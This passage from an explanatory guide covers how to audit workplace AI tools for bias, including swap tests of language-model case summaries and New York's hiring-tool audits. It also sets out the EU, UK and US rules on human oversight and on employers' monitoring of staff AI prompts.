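A tool that summarises case notes doesn't select anyone, so it has no selection rate. An auditor can instead run a swap test, giving the tool the same case twice and changing only the person's gender or name. Any consistent difference between the two sets of outputs must come from that change.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied this test to the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, created gender-swapped versions of the records and had four language models summarise them. Two were recent models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, and two were older models from the same companies, included for comparison.

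Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* reports that Gemma's summaries were more likely to omit or understate women's physical and mental health needs than similar needs in men. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in summaries about men. In an example from Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, the summary for an 84-year-old man mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the summary of the same notes for a woman called her "independent" despite her limitations.

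Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* reports that Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on the same notes, so the problem isn't common to all language models. Google has since replaced the version of Gemma that Rickman tested. The study compared the wording of summaries and didn't measure the care that anyone received. But a social worker who reads "independent" and doesn't open the notes has less reason to arrange help. More than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers. A council can't assume that its own tool resembles either model, so it should run the same test on that tool.

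To test whether a tool summarises men's and women's cases differently, an auditor might take 100 cases, swap the names, titles and pronouns, and have the tool summarise both versions. She has to leave out cases in which gender changes the medical meaning. She then lists the needs in the original notes, and a reader who doesn't know the person's gender marks which needs each summary mentions. Both summaries might mention poor mobility in 70 pairs, neither in 10, only the man's in 16 and only the woman's in 4. If gender made no difference, the 20 pairs that differ would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4 only about 1% of the time. She should also run some unaltered cases twice to see how much the summaries vary anyway.

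A swap test that changes only a person's name can miss bias linked to a postcode, a career break or a school, any of which can indicate the person's group. It also doesn't check how staff use the tool. To check that, the auditor can use the log to compare the original summaries with the versions that social workers saved. If social workers restored missing needs in 12 of 16 men's summaries but only 5 of 16 women's, their editing added to the unfairness.

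### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the calculations. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader categories. In one of DCWP's examples, men have a higher selection rate than women and Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.84, but the ratio for Black men is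 0.81. In small groups, a single selection can change the ratio substantially. In the same example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers rarely interview everyone in the top half, so this comparison can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. If half of each group at the invented company scored above the median, the impact ratio would be 1.00. But if the company interviewed only the top 30 people, 25 from group A and 5 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews would be 0.40.

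The law poorly covers how staff use a tool. It applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. It doesn't cover an employer whose recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight, although their overrides could still be unfair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that DCWP's rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. The invented company might publish 0.96 or 0.70, depending on how its auditor reads the rules.

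The published ratio may not describe the employer's own applicants, because several employers can share one audit based on their combined data. A reader often can't tell how much of the data came from any one of them. The law sets no minimum ratio, and according to DCWP's guidance, employers don't have to act on the result. However, JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that continuing to use a tool after seeing evidence of unequal effects carries legal risk.

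Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published from July 2023 to early November 2024, in 44 reports that 31 employers and tool suppliers had posted. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

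At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of those audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Some audits used test data, which the law allows when there is too little data from real applicants. In at least one of these, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results had nothing to do with the tool.

The city's enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

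DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations could show how recruiters use a score, which published ratios can't. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff and was examining algorithmic decisions. Employers therefore probably can't count on the same leniency.

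### Missing data on protected traits

Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. In 83% of the New York audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was available for.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown group, the lowest possible selection rate for a group assumes that all of them belonged to it and that none was selected. The highest assumes that all belonged to it and that all were selected:

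selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

Suppose the invented company had another 20 applicants who didn't state their group. Group B's interview rate could be anywhere from 21/120 (17.5%) to 41/120 (34%). With group A's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.58 or as high as 1.14, even though only 6% of applicants didn't state their group.

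Under this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the New York audits could have been below 0.8. The assumption is deliberately extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

An auditor can narrow the range if she knows how many of the 20 got an interview. If 5 did, group B's rate is between 21/115 and 26/105, which gives a ratio between 0.61 and 0.83. She should publish that range beside the 0.70.

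Better data on applicants' race would improve the audit. Applicants are probably more willing to give their race if the form explains why it is needed and recruiters can't see the answers. Guessing race from names avoids having to ask, but it can misclassify enough people to create a false gap between groups or hide a real one. The law also restricts how an organisation may collect and use such sensitive data.

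Standard categories make audits comparable, and New York's come from a workforce report that employers file with the federal government. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that report. If it is abolished, employers could still use the categories but would have to collect the information for their own purposes.

### What to do with a finding

The remedy depends on which step caused the unfairness. At the invented company the overrides caused the gap, so replacing the tool would waste money. Banning overrides would restore the ratio of 0.96, but it would also stop recruiters from correcting the tool. For example, if the seven people removed from group B lacked a compulsory licence, the company would interview people it couldn't employ. Recruiters also shouldn't simply add people from group B until the ratio passes, because choosing applicants by group may be disparate treatment.

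If the inquiry finds that the recruiters' reasons were poor, the company needs to give them guidance on when to override the tool. It could allow recruiters to remove an applicant only for failing a requirement in the job description, which they would have to name. A recruiter who wants to add an applicant because of volunteer work would have to check the other rejected applicants for similar experience. A second person could approve overrides until the next audit.

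Training should use the company's own cases. Recruiters could judge some of the 24 files again with the groups hidden, then compare their answers with the original decisions. If one recruiter made most of the harmful overrides, talking to her is more useful than training everyone, though the auditor should first check whether she handled the hardest vacancies.

If the tool's output is unfair, the organisation or its supplier has to change the tool. National Law Review lists adjusting score thresholds, replacing or removing the features that cause the unfairness, and changing when or how staff use the tool. A council whose summaries play down women's needs could switch models and repeat the swap test. If no change works, it should withdraw the tool. If the unfairness comes from how staff choose which cases to use the tool on, the simplest rule is to use it for every application for a given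 job or for none.

Correcting the process doesn't help the people it has already harmed. The company should reopen the seven removals, along with the files of people in group B who resembled those added from group A, and offer an interview to anyone rejected without good reason. If the job has gone, it can offer an interview for the next suitable vacancy. A council has more to put right, because a woman whose summary left out her poor mobility may still be living without the help she needs. It should use its logs to find every summary the faulty version produced, and first check those that led to a refusal or a reduction in care.

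## What does the law require, and how far may an employer monitor staff?

EU law will soon require organisations that use certain AI tools to keep logs and to put competent people in charge of overseeing the tools. A council needs these logs to trace every summary that a faulty model produced.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Its main oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those for ranking job applicants.

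*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. That is a modest requirement, since awareness doesn't guarantee that overseers will catch errors. The physicians in the randomised trial described earlier had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong advice still misled them.

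*Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Poland's job centres would have struggled to meet that standard because their advisers had too little training and too much work. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

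Deployers of a high-risk system must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers must also tell applicants, claimants and others when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. *Better Together*, a paper by the legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, criticises the AI Act for having no provisions on organisational oversight or on how long human oversight should last. An employer could therefore appoint a trained overseer with full authority and never find out whether she catches any errors.

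### Which workplace tools are high-risk

*Annex III* to the Act lists the high-risk uses. In employment, they include selecting applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers. A tool that only answers questions about annual leave is not listed. Outside employment, the list includes tools that assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits.

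The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human reviewer doesn't affect a tool's classification because it can't change what the tool is for. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Commission's *Employment* page classes a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. It classes a tool that only confirms a professional accreditation against an official register as exempt, because this is a narrow procedural task. The invented company with 300 applicants would therefore have a high-risk ranking tool, but could add an exempt tool to check the compulsory licence.

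An AI tool that looks for bias in past hiring decisions is also exempt, provided that it uses anonymised data and doesn't assess identifiable recruiters or applicants. But an AI tool that scores each named recruiter's overrides for an auditor may be high-risk, because it evaluates staff, and so may software that reads prompt logs and ranks employees by how well they use AI. Calculating override rates in an ordinary spreadsheet avoids this problem.

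### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The reasons it gives are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Articles 14 and 26 themselves did not change.

Some employers may be exempt from these duties for much longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before December 2027, the rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model are also exempt. A private employer could therefore buy an older hiring tool in 2028 and have no duties under Article 26. Frequent updates may end the exemption for many tools, depending on which changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

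The AI literacy duty already applies to every deployer, not only those with high-risk systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "take measures to support" the development of that knowledge, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. In practice, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), employers should document their training but need not certify each person's competence. The stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent will still apply.

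The regulation also makes it easier to audit for bias. The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing data about race, religion, health and certain other sensitive matters. A new Article 4a lets deployers do so, exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias that could cause discrimination or other serious harm. Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
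- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others wouldn't do.

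According to Lewis Silkin, the Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but the EU's legislators restored the strict one. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias.

Sex and age are not among the GDPR's special categories, so an employer can compare men's and women's interview rates without relying on Article 4a, though the ordinary data protection rules still apply. For race, the ban on access by other parties could make it hard to use an outside auditor, so the employer might have to do the calculation itself and give the auditor only the totals. The article may also cover bias that comes from recruiters overriding a tool, since the regulation's preamble mentions bias resulting from deployers' actions, but how far it does so is unclear.

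### When a human decision counts as automated

The GDPR already applies, whatever the AI Act's timetable. Its Article 22, which the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out in full, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

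The CJEU's judgment makes it much harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve" on each one. A German woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information agency, sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the personal data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score but described its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

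The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it without the necessary information, which it didn't have.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). National Law Review summarises the test as whether the client "draws strongly" on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", even if people took part in the process.

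The judgment sets no percentage above which a human decision counts as automated, and it concerns the score's role in the decision, not its accuracy. An organisation whose staff rarely override a very accurate tool could therefore appear to let the tool decide, so it needs records of what else they considered. A recruiter who reads each CV, compares it with the job description and writes down a reason has a much better case than one who invites the top ten names on a list.

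The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. In 2026 a draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary on the negotiations by the digital rights group EDRi. That draft was not the final law, so organisations should follow its progress.

### The United Kingdom and three US states

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Since February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

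This wording addresses token approval more directly than the EU's, but failing the test has milder consequences. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK generally allows such decisions if the organisation informs the person and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender with a token reviewer may therefore be able to continue if it adds these safeguards, while a German one may first need a legal exception.

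California's privacy regulations are more specific about what the reviewer must do. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, businesses that let a tool make significant decisions without such a person, including on hiring and dismissal, must comply with rules on notice, opting out and access to information. The three conditions resemble the means and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, but they don't cover tiredness or motivation.

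Since October 2025, separate California rules on discrimination at work have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois employers may not use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for such groups. They must also tell staff that they use AI for these purposes. Having a person approve each decision is not in itself a defence, because the ban depends on the AI's effect.

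Colorado's position is the least settled. Its 2024 law provided for appeals against some AI-assisted decisions, with human review where feasible. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to the end of June, and efforts to replace it continued. FordHarrison's *AI Use in the Workplace* (2026), a law firm's note from January, still lists Colorado among the states whose AI employment laws take effect that year. Employers there should check the current statute before relying on any summary from early 2026.

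### May an employer read staff's prompts?

A prompt log can show much more about an employee than a finished letter. An adviser may type a question she would be embarrassed to ask her manager, or mention her illness when asking for help with an email. In Europe, an employer needs a legal basis for reading such records. Consent rarely provides one, because staff can't easily refuse.

The leading European case on monitoring workplace messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A company had dismissed an engineer for personal use of a messaging account he had opened to answer customers. It had recorded his messages, including personal ones to his brother and fiancée. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy because the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go, or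 whether the company could have achieved its aim less intrusively.

The judgment distinguishes between monitoring the flow of messages and reading their content, which is useful for prompt logs. If the tenants' advice service wants to know whether advisers open the guidance, it can check a record of opened documents without reading any prompts. If it wants to know whether they paste in medical reports, a person or a program has to examine what they enter. Whether reading prompts passes the test of necessity therefore depends on what the service wants to find out. Proportionality then requires the service to weigh the harm it is trying to prevent against the intrusion. The risk of leaked medical reports could justify reading some prompts, but would hardly justify a permanent recording of every adviser's screen.

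In 2024 the French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company's software took regular screenshots and counted short periods without keyboard or mouse activity as time not worked, although staff may have been on the phone or in a meeting.

An employer can choose among three levels of detail:

| What the employer examines | What it can learn | When this is reasonable |
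|---|---|---|
| Totals for a team | How many people use the approved tool, and how often anyone opens a source | Routinely |
| A random sample, with codes instead of names | Whether staff enter permitted data, check sources and record reviews | In scheduled audits |
| One person's named records | What she entered, what she checked and what she had been told | After specific evidence of a serious breach |

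Even totals can identify people in a small team. If only two advisers handle eviction cases, each can work out the other's figures from the total, so the service should combine their figures with those of a larger group.

Software can reduce how many prompts people have to read, but its flags are a poor basis for discipline. Suppose advisers enter 10,000 prompts and 50 of them contain forbidden data. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will flag about 344 prompts, but only 45 of those will be real breaches. A manager who reprimanded someone for every flag would be wrong in about seven cases out of eight.

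Before monitoring starts, the employer should tell staff what it records, why, who can read the records, how long it keeps them and whether they can affect appraisals. A handbook sentence such as "we may monitor IT systems" covers none of this. Using audit logs later for a different purpose, such as deciding bonuses, would conflict with the GDPR's principle that data serve a specified purpose.

Some countries require employers to do more than inform staff. In Germany, the works council, which represents staff, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT. The staff were using private accounts through a browser, so the employer couldn't see what they entered. If the employer had bought a company version with central logs, the works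 council would probably have had a much stronger claim. An employer with such logs can use them to show oversight, but it also has to negotiate with the works council over how it will use them.

### What monitoring does to performance and stress

On average, monitoring does not seem to improve staff performance, a benefit for which an employer might accept some loss of privacy. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but it did increase stress. Staff attitudes were better where organisations monitored more openly and less invasively.

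Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached similar conclusions in an earlier meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, practically zero. For stress it was 0.11, so monitoring accounted for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Monitored staff were also slightly less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more likely to break rules or otherwise harm their employer.

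These averages come mostly from other kinds of work and monitoring, such as counting calls or keystrokes, so they don't show what happens when an employer logs prompts. Even if logging prompts doesn't make anyone work faster, it may be worth doing to help an auditor detect misuse, which these averages don't measure.

Audit and feedback, by contrast, modestly improved practice in Cochrane's review. This may be because the health professionals learned how their work compared with a clear standard, while many monitored workers know only that someone is watching. An employer that collects logs but never discusses the results with staff will probably cause them stress without improving their work.

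### The penalty for admitting AI use

Rules that require staff to disclose their use of AI can make those who comply look less competent. For *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 software engineers to assess the same piece of code. Some believed another engineer had written it with AI, and others believed it was written without AI. Both groups rated the code's quality about the same, but those who thought the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower.

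Women's competence ratings fell by 13% when they used AI, compared with 6% for men, although the code was identical. Engineers who didn't use AI themselves judged most harshly. Among these engineers, men penalised women who used AI 26% more severely than they penalised men who used it.

A year after the company in the study offered its engineers an AI coding assistant, 41% of them had tried it, but only 31% of the women had. In a follow-up survey, many engineers expected others to think less of them for using AI. That fits the idea that women avoided the assistant to protect their reputations, but the adoption figures can't prove it, since women may also have had different jobs or less time to experiment.

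The penalty extends beyond engineers. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with more than 4,400 people. Participants expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI, and evaluators did judge AI users more harshly. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the user, but that trust fell further when someone else exposed it, so hiding AI use is risky.

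An audit can reproduce the same unfairness. An auditor who sees from a disclosure note that a woman used AI may mark the woman's letter more strictly than a man's. The auditor should therefore score each letter's accuracy without knowing who wrote it or whether AI helped, and check disclosure afterwards.

### How closely to watch

The argument for close monitoring is that employers can't correct problems they don't know about. Ontario's government, for example, was unable to check uploads to AI websites. FordHarrison warns that in a dispute over an employment decision, an employer may have to identify the AI tools involved, produce the prompts, and show who reviewed the output and how. Without those records, an employer may be unable to prove that it oversaw the tool carefully, even if it did.

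One objection to close monitoring is that it may reduce recorded breaches without improving conduct. An adviser who expects her manager to read every prompt has a reason to use her own phone, where the service has no record. The evidence for this is indirect. The experiments on disclosure show that admitting AI use can harm the person who admits it, but they didn't test whether monitored staff switch to unapproved tools. The risk is plausible enough that an employer should compare use of the approved tool before and after it introduces monitoring. A sudden fall in use would be a bad sign, even if recorded breaches fell too.

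An employer can avoid much of the conflict by keeping detailed records but restricting who can connect them to a name. The advice service could store its logs with a code for each adviser and let the auditor read only the sample. A second person, perhaps a staff representative, would hold the list of codes and release a name only for reasons agreed beforehand, such as evidence that someone had uploaded medical records to a public site. The service would also record each time someone opened the logs. In a team of twenty, the auditor may recognise someone's writing, so she should also have a duty of confidentiality.

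These records would have been enough to solve the problem with the missing passages. The auditor didn't need to know who the advisers were, only that seven of the nine letters came from advisers working at home. If one adviser's code had accounted for nearly all the faults, she could have asked for the name so that a senior colleague could offer help. The adviser should be able to see the records and explain them before anyone draws a conclusion.

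The service can also make it easier for staff to be honest about using AI. It could put the same note about AI on every letter that advisers prepare with the approved tool, so that readers can infer little from it about any one adviser's ability. Managers could describe their own use of AI, including mistakes they caught. The service could promise in writing not to discipline staff who promptly report an unapproved tool or an accidental upload, except for deliberate or repeated serious breaches. Above all, the approved tool has to do the job, or advisers will have a reason to use another one, however well the service protects their privacy.
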